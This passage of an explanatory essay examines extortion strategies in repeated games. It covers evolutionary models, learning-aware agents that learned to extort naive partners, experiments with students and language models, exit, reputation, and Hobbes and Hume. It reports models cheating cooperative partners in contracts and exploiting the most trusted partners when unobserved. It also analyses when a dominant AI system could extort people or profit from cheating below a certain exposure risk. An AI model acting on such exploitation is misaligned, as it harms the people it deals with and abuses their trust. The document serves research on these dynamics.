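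In a very small population, beating one's partner is nearly the same as beating everyone. If there are only two players, an extortioner who earns 3.73 has nearly twice the cooperator's 1.91, and it makes no difference that two cooperators would each have earned 3. In a larger population, cooperators also meet each other, which raises their average. Hilbe and colleagues found that extortion lost its advantage above about 10 players, with the costs and benefits they chose. In a direct contest with win-stay, lose-shift, an extortioner with χ = 3 is at a disadvantage in any population of more than four.

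Extortion can also last when extortioners and their partners belong to separate populations, such as buyers and sellers, rulers and subjects, or a host species and the microbes inside it, because extortioners then never have to deal with one another. Once their partners always cooperate, extortioners are tempted to defect constantly, which would earn them 5 instead of 3.73, but switching destroys the partners' reason to cooperate. Extortioners who stick to their strategy therefore benefit most. An extortioner who cannot change its terms is also harder to bargain with, because a partner cannot hope to wear it down.

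Whether one side can extort the other depends on how fast each adapts. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts and microbes playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with each species evolving according to its payoffs. When both evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other. When the microbes evolved faster, they gained at first because they adjusted quickly to whatever their hosts were doing. In the long run, however, the hosts evolved extortion strategies and took on average more than 90 per cent of the surplus. Biologists call it the Red King effect when the slower-evolving species gets the larger share.

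This reverses the usual intuition that fast learners exploit slow ones. The fast learner treats the slow learner's behaviour as fixed and adapts to it, so the slow learner in effect sets the terms. This result depends on the fast learner adapting without foresight. If it understood what was happening, it could refuse the terms, as Press and Dyson's partner with a "theory of mind" does, or set its own.

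### When learning agents exploit each other

Many AI systems learn to play games by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and repeating those that bring more reward. The simplest of these systems, which researchers call naive learners, treat their partner as part of the environment, much as Press and Dyson's evolutionary partner does.

Naive learners, which accept a change of strategy only if it raises their own payoff, do badly with each other. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of them playing a donation game where helping costs 1 and gives the partner 2. Only about 6 per cent of pairs reached mutual cooperation, and most ended up defecting. When the researchers replaced one of the two with a learner that tries to raise the pair's total payoff when the scores are close and to narrow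 the gap when they are not, most pairs reached almost full cooperation. The fairer learner loses at first by cooperating occasionally, but its cooperation is conditional, which eventually makes cooperating the selfish partner's best reply.

Whether selfish or fairer learning wins depends on how long players learn. McAvoy and colleagues had the two compete in a population and judged each by its payoff after a given number of learning steps. Selfish learning won when there were fewer than about 20 steps. After about 60, the fairer rule won even if only one player in a thousand used it at the start. The rule had to value both the total payoff and equality. Selfish partners exploited learners that valued only the total, and learners that valued only equality often settled for equally low scores.

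Selfish learning did survive in some games where two selfish learners tend to reach the highest possible total payoff, even if they divide it unfairly. Evolution in the model depends on a learning rule's average payoff, not on how evenly the rule's users share the total. Unfairness therefore doesn't make a way of learning unstable unless it also reduces the players' total payoff.

Exploitation can also last when neither side is cleverer or more stubborn. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, modelled two identical learners, each of which gradually adjusts how often it cooperates after the other cooperates or defects. With the standard payoffs, some pairs settled permanently into one player cooperating more and earning less. The exploited player had done all it could to raise its score, given how the other was playing.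 Physicists call it symmetry breaking when a system with identical parts ends up in a lopsided state.

Very small differences in the starting strategies could decide which player earned more, or whether both cooperated or both defected instead. The payoffs also mattered. When Fujimoto and Kaneko raised the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4.5, only full cooperation and full defection remained as outcomes. In their model, lasting exploitation is possible only if defecting gains more against a cooperator (T − R) than against a defector (P − S). The standard payoffs meet this condition, with gains of 2 and 1.

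A learning agent can also exploit its partner deliberately, by accounting for how its own actions will change what the partner learns. This is called opponent shaping. An early method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), dates from 2018. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues developed a more efficient one in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024). Their learning-aware agent plays a long series of games against the same naive learner, which updates its strategy as they play. Because the agent's reward covers the whole series, it can accept a worse result now to teach the partner a habit it can exploit later.

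Trained against naive learners, these agents learned to extort them much as Press and Dyson had described, without being given the formula. One version first coaxed its partner into cooperating, then defected towards the end of the series, when the partner had little time left to respond. In a game about harvesting apples and cleaning a polluted river, learning-aware agents left most of the cleaning to their naive partners, but the partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods.

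When Meulemans and colleagues took two agents that had learned to extort naive partners and trained them against each other, they learned to cooperate. An extortion strategy makes cooperation the best reply, so each agent pushed the other to cooperate more. But agents that trained only with other learning-aware agents from the start kept defecting against each other, because they had no chance to see how a partner's learning responds to their actions. In groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents, the learning-aware ones reached stable cooperation with each other and continued to extort the naive ones.

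LOLA agents cooperated when they anticipated a few steps of each other's learning, but when they anticipated many steps, each tried to extort the other and both earned little, as two of Press and Dyson's extortioners would. Looking further ahead hurt both agents because each planned for a partner that would give in.

These experiments used simple games and small populations, so they don't establish how often more general AI systems would behave this way. They do show that training an agent to maximise its own long-run reward among partners that learn naively can be enough to produce extortion. They also show that an extortioner can start cooperating when it meets an equal, although this depends on whom the agents met earlier in training.

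### Copies of one AI system, and a system without equals

Software is easy to copy, so a successful AI system might deal with copies of itself far more often than a person or an animal would. Suppose a system extorts everyone with χ = 3, its other partners give in, and a share f of its dealings is with its own copies. It earns 3.73 from the other partners and 1 from the copies. It would earn 3 by cooperating fairly with everyone, so extortion earns less than fair cooperation once f exceeds 4/15, or about 27 per cent.

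That calculation assumes that the system cannot recognise its copies. If it can, it earns 3 from them and 3.73 from everyone else, and extortion is advantageous however many copies there are. Adami and Hintze considered strategies that check for a tag and extort only those who lack it. *The Art of War*, a later study of population games, reports their finding that zero-determinant strategies can be effective if players can identify their opponents, including copies of themselves. Recognising copies may be easier for AI systems than for animals, since AI systems could compare source code, as in Tennenholtz's scheme. A tag that is easier to fake than source code would protect an extortioner only until others learned to imitate it.

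Copies of the same system might not be in a prisoner's dilemma, because they have no reason to extort each other if they share one goal. The problem returns when they work for different people. If one copy negotiates for a buyer and the other for a seller, they have opposing instructions despite having the same code, and recognising each other doesn't remove the conflict.

The argument that extortion undermines itself by spreading would not apply to a single dominant AI system, because a system with no rivals never meets another extortioner. Its situation is closer to the model of two separate populations, with the system on one side and people on the other. A system whose behaviour stays fixed while millions of people individually adjust to it would resemble the slowly evolving host. If the system adapted faster than people and their institutions, the Red King effect would favour the people,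 but only if the system adapted without foresight. A system that models how people learn would not have that weakness.

Extortion still requires the weaker side to have something to offer. A partner that can get 1 a round by defecting will not accept less, which limits the extortioner to 4.33 a round with the standard payoffs. A system that could get more than that without anyone's cooperation would have no reason to offer people even extortionate terms.

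## Experiments in which people and language models were extorted

An extortion strategy benefits its user only if the partner gives in. In theory, a partner who wants the highest possible score will give in, but real partners may resent the terms, fail to work them out, or respond out of habit. Experimenters have tested extortion strategies on students and, more recently, on language models.

### Students who would not give in

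Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 first-year biology students each play 60 rounds against a computer program. The students did not know how long the game would last and were not told that their opponent was a program. McAvoy and colleagues list the payoffs in a later reanalysis. They were the standard ones in tenths of a euro, so mutual cooperation paid each side €0.30 a round and mutual defection €0.10.

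Sixteen students played against the extortion rule from the previous section (χ = 3), and 14 played against a milder extortion rule (χ = 1.5). The other 30 played against one of two generous programs, which always cooperate after the partner cooperates and sometimes cooperate after the partner defects.

| Program | Program's earnings per round if the student always cooperated | Actual earnings per round |
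|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion (χ = 3) | €0.373 | €0.192 |
| Mild extortion (χ = 1.5) | €0.331 | €0.208 |
| Mild generosity | €0.300 | €0.235 |
| Strong generosity | €0.300 | €0.237 |

Both extortioners outscored the students they played, but both earned less than either generous program. Students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds with the extortioners and 68 per cent with the generous programs. Cooperation with the generous programs rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten. Cooperation with the extortioners rose from 30 to 40 per cent, which was not statistically significant. A third of the extorted students never cooperated in the last ten rounds, compared with one of the 30 students who had a generous partner.

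Students who refused to cooperate also lost money themselves. For each 10 percentage points less often that a student cooperated with the strong extortioner, the student lost about 1.1 cents a round and the program lost about 2.9. Economists call this costly punishment, because the punisher gives up money to make someone else lose more. The term fits only because an extortioner rewards cooperation, so refusing lowers the player's own earnings. Against a partner who always defects, a player earns more by not cooperating, so refusing is in the player's own interest. Hilbe and colleagues point out that an experiment with two human players could hardly show this kind of costly punishment, because the researchers would not know the partner's strategy and so could not tell whether refusing cost the player money.

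Hilbe and colleagues doubt that the students had simply failed to discover that cooperation earned them more, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar rewards. With the strong versions, switching from never cooperating to always cooperating would have earned a student about 9 cents more a round from the extortioner and about 8 cents more from the generous program. The researchers think fairness mattered more. The most profitable strategy led to equal earnings with a generous program but to the most unequal outcome with an extortioner. More than half of the students said afterwards that equality had influenced their decisions.

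But the students could have produced nearly the same result just by reacting to their partner's last move. Across the whole experiment, they cooperated 81 per cent of the time if the partner had cooperated in the previous round and 22 per cent if it had defected. A student who cooperated at those rates with every partner would cooperate in 33 to 42 per cent of rounds with the two extortioners and 60 to 65 per cent with the two generous programs. The extortioners defect more, so they provoke more defection. After mutual defection, they also never cooperate first, whereas the generous programs sometimes do. So the students may not have noticed that anyone was extorting them.

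The extortioner loses the same amount over 60 rounds either way. The cause matters in a longer game, because people may drop a habit once they notice it hurts them, whereas resentment could last.

### When people know that the partner is a program

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) had 256 students play against either the strong extortioner or the strong generous program for 60 or 500 rounds, and told half of the students that their partner was a computer.

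| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Students not told | Generosity earned more | Generosity earned more, by a wider margin |
| Students told | No clear difference | Extortion earned more, 2.94 against 2.26 a round |

Extortion therefore worked only with both a long game and disclosure. Under those conditions, students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.13 a round, more than the 3 that each player gets from mutual cooperation. The fixed ratio between the two scores implies that students averaged about 1.65 a round against the extortioner over the whole game, compared with about 2.75 against the generous program.

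The generous program did about as well here as in the earlier German experiment, where it earned the equivalent of 2.37. The extortioner earned 2.94, up from 1.92 in the German experiment. The students in the long, disclosed game came to accept terms that the German students had refused.

Even so, 2.94 is less than the 3 a round that two steady cooperators each earn. After 500 rounds the extortioner was about 28 points behind a steady cooperator, and at its late rate of 3.13 it would have needed about 220 more rounds to catch up. It beat a weak rival, a program that bears three-quarters of any shortfall from full cooperation. None of the students played against tit for tat, which splits the shortfall equally. So the experiment shows that extortion can beat one milder policy, but not that it beats every milder policy.

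Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine than from another person. In support, they found that students who knew about the program were more likely to cooperate straight after it defected. But those students also had reason to think that punishment was pointless, since a program may follow the same rule whatever anyone does to it, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Wang and colleagues leave open whether people would respond the same way to a human they knew was using a fixed strategy.

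These explanations have different implications for an AI system that deals openly with the same people for years. If people simply resent machines less, such a system could extort them more easily than a person could. If they give in because they think the machine cannot change, a system that visibly adapts to its users would lose that advantage, because users would again have reason to hold out for better terms. People may also see an AI system as acting for the company that runs it, and resent the company.

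Telling people that they are dealing with a program would not be enough to protect them from extortion. In the 500-round games, students who knew that they were playing a program were easier to extort than those who did not. This evidence is limited, because each group had only 32 students, the stakes were small, and the students could not leave the game. Five hundred quick rounds in a laboratory also differ from years of dealings.

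### Bonuses, public records and the power to replace a partner

Computer programs did the extorting in both of those experiments. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) examines whether people extort each other. Pairs of students played 49 rounds, some for the normal payoffs alone. In a second group, one member of each pair could also win €10 by finishing with at least 10 per cent more than the partner, and in a third group either member could. The bonus was large, since the average player earned only about €9 to €11 from the game itself.

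Without a bonus, several players used something close to a generous strategy, and none appeared to extort. When a bonus was offered, cooperation fell from 55 to 35 per cent of decisions, and mutual defection rose from 24 to about 45 per cent of rounds. Eighteen players were the only one in their pair who could win the bonus. Ten of them won it, and most winners played in a way that resembled extortion. Their partners often retaliated by defecting, but the extortioners did not respond by cooperating more.

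Excluding the bonus, these extortioners earned less than the generous players in the group that wasn't offered one. They earned more in total only because the experimenters paid them for beating their partners. An AI system trained to get more than whoever it negotiates with would have the same incentive to extort, even when this reduced its total gain.

Becks and Milinski also asked the players how much they would like to play with the same partner again, from 1 ("very much") to 7 ("not at all"). Generous players received an average of 2.0 from their partners, whereas extortioners who could win the bonus when their partners could not received 5.1. These ratings did not harm the extortioners, because nobody could change partners.

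Extortion did succeed without a bonus in a different game. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, argue that extortion lasts only if it is part of an equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only their own. In their game, one player decides whether to trust the other, who decides at the same time whether to honour that trust. The second player earns 4 from mutual cooperation but can earn more by honouring trust only some of the time. The first player still does better by trusting, as long as the second honours that trust more than a quarter of the time.

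Partners changed every round. In one version, the first player saw only what the second player had done in the previous round, and no second player averaged more than 4. In the other version, the first player saw how often the second player had cooperated so far. There, 34 per cent of second players averaged more than 4 when they chose round by round, and 59 per cent did when they chose a fixed rate of cooperation in advance.

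Someone who sees only the last move cannot distinguish a partner who cooperates three times out of four from one who never does. If they trust both, the partner may as well always defect, so they have to punish every defection. Someone who sees the full record can accept partners who cooperate three times out of four and punish only those who cooperate less often. The record therefore let extortioners commit to terms that were unfair but still worth accepting. A public record does limit how much exploiters can take, but here it also made moderate exploitation stable.

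Extortioners also benefited from being able to replace their partners. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016) describes an experiment in which one student, the central player, played separate prisoner's dilemmas with two others. In 17 groups, the partners stayed the same for all 60 rounds. In another 29, a third partner waited without earning anything, and every ten rounds the central player could swap one of the active partners for the one waiting.

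The researchers classified one of the 17 central players without this power as an extortioner, and 13 of the 29 with it. These 13 cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds, and their partners in 59 per cent. They earned 27.1 cents per interaction, compared with 22.1 cents for central players who had the same power but did not extort. The extortioners' partners earned 16.1 cents instead of 22.1.

In the 2014 experiment, refusing to cooperate hurt the extortioner more than the student who refused, but here students who refused often lost their places. Partners who cooperated in half of the rounds or fewer had a 51 per cent chance of being replaced, compared with 17 per cent for those who cooperated more. Only a few partners tried to resist an extortioner, and they were usually replaced soon afterwards. An AI system with millions of interchangeable users would have similar power over each of them,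 if they depended on it more than it depended on them.

The 5-cent gain may overstate the benefit of extortion, because the central players chose whether to extort, and those with compliant partners may have been more tempted to do so. The extortioners also earned less than the 30 cents that steady mutual cooperation would have paid. But groups without an extortioner fell well short of steady cooperation too, with both sides cooperating in only 52 per cent of rounds. More than half of the central players who could replace their partners did not use that power to extort them.

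Open threats have had mixed results. *Peer effects on compliance with extortive requests* describes an earlier experiment in which one player demanded money from another each round and could punish a refusal. Most victims paid, and those making the demands punished more often and more severely as they gained experience, although in theory self-interested players would never punish or pay. But Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, found little benefit from punishment when strong players met weak ones in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Adding punishment did not help and sometimes provoked retaliation.

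### Small language models against the same programs

An AI system can also be the victim of extortion. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran the four programs from the 2014 experiment against five small language models with openly available weights. Three were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and two were instruction-tuned models, trained mainly to follow requests. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each program.

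The third column below shows how much more often, in percentage points, each model cooperated with the generous programs than with the extortioners. The last column shows how much less often it cooperated after cooperating alone than after mutual cooperation.

| Model | Type | Extra cooperation with generous programs | Drop after cooperating alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 53 | 93 |
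| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 33 | 47 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Reasoning | 2 | 9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Instruction-tuned | 7 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction-tuned | −12 | −28 |

The human students' gap was 34 points, almost the same as DeepSeek's. Qwen withdrew cooperation from extortioners more sharply than people did. The two types of model don't divide cleanly, though, because Olmo hardly distinguished between the programs. Llama cooperated more often after its partner had exploited it. Constant defection would take advantage of such a partner even more effectively than an extortion strategy.

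Qwen may have refused to cooperate because of how it calculated its payoffs, rather than to punish its partner. In its written reasoning, it often assumed that the partner would cooperate with some fixed probability p. Defecting then earns 4p + 1 on average and cooperating earns 3p, so defecting always looks better. This calculation is correct for a single round but leaves out how Qwen's move affects what the partner does next. Jung and colleagues added a reminder that the best choice in a single round may not give the highest total score. The gap between Qwen's cooperation with generous partners and with extortionate ones then widened from 53 to 80 points, because it kept cooperating with the generous programs. Its cooperation with the extortioners still collapsed, although full cooperation would have earned it more against them too. The reminder did not help Llama.

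The comparison with people is rough because the study's standard prompt gave the exact number of rounds, which the students did not know. Knowing when the game will stop gives a calculating player a reason to defect near the end.

The study also tested how reputation affects the way models treat strangers. In single-round games, each model saw its partner's public score, from −5 to +5, based on the partner's recent cooperation. Reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high-scoring partners than with low-scoring ones, and instruction-tuned models 37 points more often. Reasoning models also cooperated about 12 points more often when they knew future partners would see their choice, compared with 4 points for instruction-tuned models. When the choice was private, reasoning models sometimes defected more often against partners with a perfect score than against those one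 point below. Jung and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to exploit the most trustworthy partners when doing so would not affect the model's own reputation.

In their last test, each of five copies of a model played ten rounds with every other copy. When two of the five had instructions to keep cooperating despite occasional defections, the other three cooperated about 9 percentage points more often if they were reasoning models and about 10 points less often if they were instruction-tuned.

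Some refusals come from misreading the partner. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Das, Dube and a co-author (2026) studied a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, repeatedly checking during its reasoning what kind of opponent it believed it was facing. Once the model worked out that a partner always cooperated, it began to defect. Against tit for tat, it ended almost half of the rounds with the wrong belief about its opponent. As mutual defections accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit for tat for a player who always defects, and so it kept defecting. In 95 per cent of the rounds against tit for tat that ended with a wrong belief, the model had identified the strategy correctly earlier in its reasoning, then abandoned that answer.

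An extortioner should be even easier to mistake for a constant defector, because it returns cooperation only some of the time. This mistake would hurt the extortioner, since extortion works only on partners who learn that they do better by cooperating.

### Tests of stronger models

Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters may not behave like the much larger ones that companies use as agents. Some tests of other models suggest that they would resist exploitation. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) reports a tournament in which language models played against 240 well-known strategies. The models were cooperative but responded to provocation, and they adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent switched strategy during a game.

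In Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, 25 models from seven developers played 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Many of the more cooperative models were also quick to retaliate. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its partner defected. Human students cooperated 81 per cent of the time after cooperation and 22 per cent after defection, so they were far more forgiving.

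A player with Opus 4.6's two rates would soon fall into mutual defection with the χ = 3 extortioner, cooperating in about 9 per cent of rounds. The extortioner would earn about 1.3 a round, little more than the 1 it would get from constant mutual defection. These estimates are rough, because the rates combine several games and opponents and Affonso tested the frontier models only once in each condition. Over a long game, a model might also shift towards giving in because doing so raises its score, as the students in the 500-round experiment seem to have done.

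Retaliation protects a player only while rounds remain. The models knew that most games would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round and never in the tenth. Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the tenth round, which makes it a better partner but leaves it open to exploitation. One large model, Llama 3.3 70B, was easy to exploit throughout because it cooperated more often after its partner defected (22 per cent) than after its partner cooperated (14 per cent).

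*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a simulated supply contract, where a customer pays and a supplier delivers in alternate weeks. When the other side never paid or never delivered, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash stopped honouring the contract at some point in 89.5 to 100 per cent of games. Some were slow to stop. As a supplier, Opus 5 lost an average of 19.6 units of profit before it gave up, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing. This is an easier test than extortion, because a player loses nothing by leaving a partner who gives nothing, whereas an extortioner gives just enough that the victim would lose a lot by leaving.

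The same models often cheated partners who kept their word. When told only to maximise their own gain, they broke the contract first in 16 to 90 per cent of games with a cooperative partner, depending on the model and its role. The rate was highest when GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer, typically withholding the last payment once all the goods had arrived. Telling the models not to cheat, or that the two sides would deal with each other again, reduced the rate to between 3 and 13 per cent. The models usually earned less as a result.

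How a model responds can also change from one version to the next. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50 per cent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent with GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's models it rose from 8 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 per cent with Gemini 3 Flash. An extortioner that had learned how much it could extract from one version might find that the next refuses the same terms or accepts terms that are worse for itself.

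## Leaving the exploiter and warning others

A victim too weak to retaliate may still be able to leave. An overcharged customer can shop elsewhere, and a badly treated worker can look for another employer. After such an exit, the exploiter loses whatever the victim would have gone on supplying. The victim can also damage the exploiter's reputation by warning other people, who then refuse to deal with it. The exploiter can therefore lose potential partners it has never met.

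Neither leaving an exploiter nor warning others requires the victim to be strong, so both could restrain an agent that has nothing to fear from retaliation. The threat to leave is also easier to believe than the threat to fight, because a worker who moves to a better job gains by carrying out the threat, while a striker loses wages.

### What each argument needs

Leaving hurts an exploiter only if the victim notices the bad deal, has a better alternative and can switch to it easily. The exploiter must also need the victim's return. A café beside a railway station loses little by serving bad coffee, because most of its customers would not have come back anyway.

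The extortion strategy with χ = 3 leaves a fully cooperative partner with 1.91 a round. Suppose the partner has a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 and could move to someone who would give it 3 a round. Moving would then gain it 10.9 in total, so it will leave unless the move itself loses it at least that much. If the best alternative gives 2 a round, moving gains only 0.9, and a loss of 1 from the move is enough to keep the partner where it is. An exploiter therefore only has to match what the victim could get elsewhere, minus what the victim would lose by moving, and that can be less than a fair share.

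Reputation also depends on someone noticing the exploitation. Other people must then receive a credible warning, recognise the exploiter when it next appears, and have someone else to deal with. A hiker dying of thirst gains nothing from knowing that the only trader in the desert is a cheat. But a victim who cannot leave may still be able to warn people who haven't yet dealt with the exploiter.

### Why an extortioner needs a partner who stays

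An extortion strategy fixes the ratio between two players' scores only over many rounds. In any single round the ratio is usually off, and the extortioner corrects it later. The extortioner can still do this when the game ends at random, if the game is likely enough to continue. But a partner who chooses when to stop can leave before the correction. For example, if the extortioner opens by cooperating, the partner can defect and leave with 5 points while the extortioner gets none.

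In *Strategic Exit and Unilateral Control*, Kangas (2026) studies games that either player can end after each round. The paper examines when one player can guarantee a fixed linear relation between the players' total scores and the expected number of rounds, whatever the other does. One such relation would be one player's surplus being three times the other's. Kangas proves that a player can guarantee only those relations that already hold, on average, within every round.

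The proof compares two partners who behave identically until one leaves and the other stays for one more round. If the relation holds for both, the extra round cannot have changed the balance.

Extortion fails this test. To balance a round, an extortioner with χ = 3 must cooperate with probability 7/11 if its partner cooperates and never cooperate if its partner defects. It can't do both because it has to choose before it sees the partner's move.

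With the standard payoffs, Kangas shows that no relation between the two scores alone passes the test. What survives is a relation that includes the length of the game, and a player can enforce it only by cooperating with the same probability p in every round:

(1 + p) × own total + (4 − p) × partner's total = 5(1 + 3p − p²) × expected number of rounds

A player who ignores what the partner does cannot extort, because extortion works by making cooperation the partner's best reply. If such a player cooperates at random half the time (p = 0.5), a partner who always cooperates earns 1.5 a round, while one who always defects earns 3.

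The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds against every possible partner, but it doesn't imply that partners will leave. In the model, a player who leaves incurs no penalty but also gains nothing, because nobody finds a new partner afterwards. With the standard payoffs, even mutual defection gives each player 1 point a round, so a partner who wanted the highest total would never leave. An extortioner facing such a partner would lose its guarantee but might keep scoring as before. Kangas notes that attaching a payoff to leaving would change the equations, and that in some other games a relation between the scores alone still holds.

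### Finding a new partner among strangers

Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, studied what happens when people who leave can start again with someone else. They simulated populations of 100 players in which higher-earning strategies became more common. Each player played a prisoner's dilemma with one partner at a time. Pairs split up by chance or because one player left, and the simulation randomly matched the single players, who knew nothing about their new partners' pasts.

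The option to leave could easily damage cooperation, because it also helps cheats. If everyone cooperates from the first round, a cheat can defect, leave and do the same to the next partner, collecting the highest payoff every time. Stable cooperation therefore needs a waiting period, in which new partners both defect for a round or more. After that they cooperate, and each leaves if the other defects.

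Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the partner 3, and each pair has an 80 per cent chance of surviving from one round to the next. Players who wait one round before cooperating average 1.6 points a round. A constant defector among them gets nothing in the first round and 3 points in the second, if the pair lasts that long. Its partner then leaves and it has to start again, so it averages about 1.33. If pairs have only a 50 per cent chance of surviving each round, both types average 1, and players have to wait longer before cooperating for defectors to do worse.

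Cooperation was 42 per cent higher with the option to leave than without it, averaged over the range of benefits and survival chances that Graser and colleagues tried. The figure depends on that range, but the option did not reduce cooperation at any point in it. One reason is that cooperators stay with each other, while defectors keep returning to the pool of single players, where they mostly meet other defectors. Populations with the option to leave also escaped universal defection sooner.

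The sorting is weak when defectors are rare. Staying and retaliating keeps the defector from moving on, whereas leaving frees it to exploit somebody else. A single powerful agent surrounded by cooperative partners is in that position, so the average result is less reassuring than it looks. The model also assumes that all players have the same power to leave and get a new partner immediately. In the earlier experiment where only the central player could replace partners, that power helped extortioners.

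### Plants that cut off their partners

Bacteria called rhizobia live in nodules, which are small swellings on soybean roots. The bacteria fix nitrogen, meaning they convert it from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. Fixing nitrogen takes energy, so we might expect bacteria that took the food but fixed no nitrogen to outgrow the rest.

In experiments published in 2003, biologists made ordinary rhizobia cheat by replacing the air around them with argon and oxygen. This cut nitrogen fixation to an estimated 1 per cent of normal. The cheats had about half the reproductive success of bacteria that fixed nitrogen normally. They did worse whether the gas surrounded a whole plant's roots, half of them or a single nodule. Within 48 hours, less oxygen was entering the cheats' nodules, which suggests that the plant was restricting the bacteria's oxygen rather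 than withholding sugar.

The soybean's response is closer to leaving a bad partner than to warning others about it. Legumes, the family that includes soybeans and peas, can't reliably recognise bad strains of bacteria and keep them out, but they can respond to what each nodule delivers. *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, by West, Kiers and colleagues, modelled such sanctions and found that they benefit the plants that impose them. A plant loses nothing by withholding resources from a poor nodule if it can use them better elsewhere. However, according to the review *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis*, it is less clear that legumes actively penalise poor nodules than that they form more and larger ones with preferred strains.

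Pea plants tolerate a mediocre bacterial partner unless they have a better one. In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) used a strain that fixes about 30 per cent as much nitrogen as a good one. Its nodules contained far fewer nitrogen-fixing cells when the plant also had the good strain than when the only other strain fixed nothing.

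Underwood and colleagues also looked at nodules that contained both a good strain and a useless one. The pea sanctioned the whole nodule, so sharing it with a good strain didn't protect the useless one, and the good strain was harmed too.

### Hobbes's Foole and Hume's knave

The philosophical version of the reputation argument goes back at least to Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who thinks that justice does not exist and that breaking an agreement is reasonable whenever it benefits him. Springborg (2010) points out in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King* that the Foole's denial of justice adapts a psalm about a fool who denies God.

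Hobbes replies by appealing to self-interest, as the Foole does. He considers cases in which the other side has already kept its part of the bargain, or in which some power can enforce it. He argues first that a choice likely to destroy you is unreasonable even if luck saves you. He then argues that nobody can survive a state of war alone, so everyone needs allies. Someone who thinks it reasonable to deceive allies can join a group only if its members misjudge him, and can stay only if they fail to see the danger. He can't reasonably count on such mistakes.

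The argument depends on the Foole needing allies. Hobbes thinks everyone needs them, because people are so nearly equal in strength that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining with others. An agent that could defend itself alone would have no reason to care whether anyone accepted it.

The argument also depends on how likely the others are to find out. Suppose an agent earns 3 a round while others accept it, 1 a round once they shun it, and 5 in a round when it cheats. With a δ of 0.9, being shunned lowers its total by 18, so cheating is worthwhile if the chance of exposure is below 2/18, or about 11 per cent. If the chance is 5 per cent each time, an agent that cheats in every round until the others find out can expect a total of 37.6, compared with 30 for an honest one. At a δ of 0.99, cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below about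 1 per cent. Hobbes can dismiss such gambles because he thinks an agent that loses one will die.

David Hume, in the *Conclusion* of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), asks whether everyone best serves their own happiness by practising every moral duty. He thinks the love of fame strengthens morality, because people who want a good name keep considering how their conduct looks to others. His hardest case is the "sensible knave", who accepts that honesty is usually the best policy and cheats only when it is safe and profitable. The knave benefits from a good reputation and protects it, so the threat of being shunned restrains only the conduct others can see.

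Hume's first reply is that an honest person values a clear conscience more than anything the knave could gain, but he concedes that this won't move someone who feels no reluctance to cheat. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) treats it as debatable whether he has a fully satisfactory answer. His second reply is that knaves mean to cheat in moderation, but sooner or later a tempting opportunity leads them to take too great a risk, and they lose everyone's trust. This may well be true of people, but it would be a weak reply to an AI system that could estimate the risk accurately and stick to its own limits.

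The small reasoning models that Jung and colleagues tested sometimes exploited the most trusted partners in private, a faint version of the knave's pattern. But the researchers told the models whether anyone would see their choice, and a real system would have to work that out for itself.

### What a reputation attaches to when the exploiter is software

A human swindler is one identifiable person, but a record of an AI system's conduct could attach to an account, a model or the company that sells it. Which of these it attaches to affects how hard the record is to escape.

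Accounts are the easiest to abandon. A system that can easily open new ones can cheat, close its account and return as a stranger, much like the cheats in the partner-choice simulations who defect and leave. Other parties can offer newcomers poor terms until they have behaved well for a while, or demand a deposit. Either measure makes cheating less profitable but also puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

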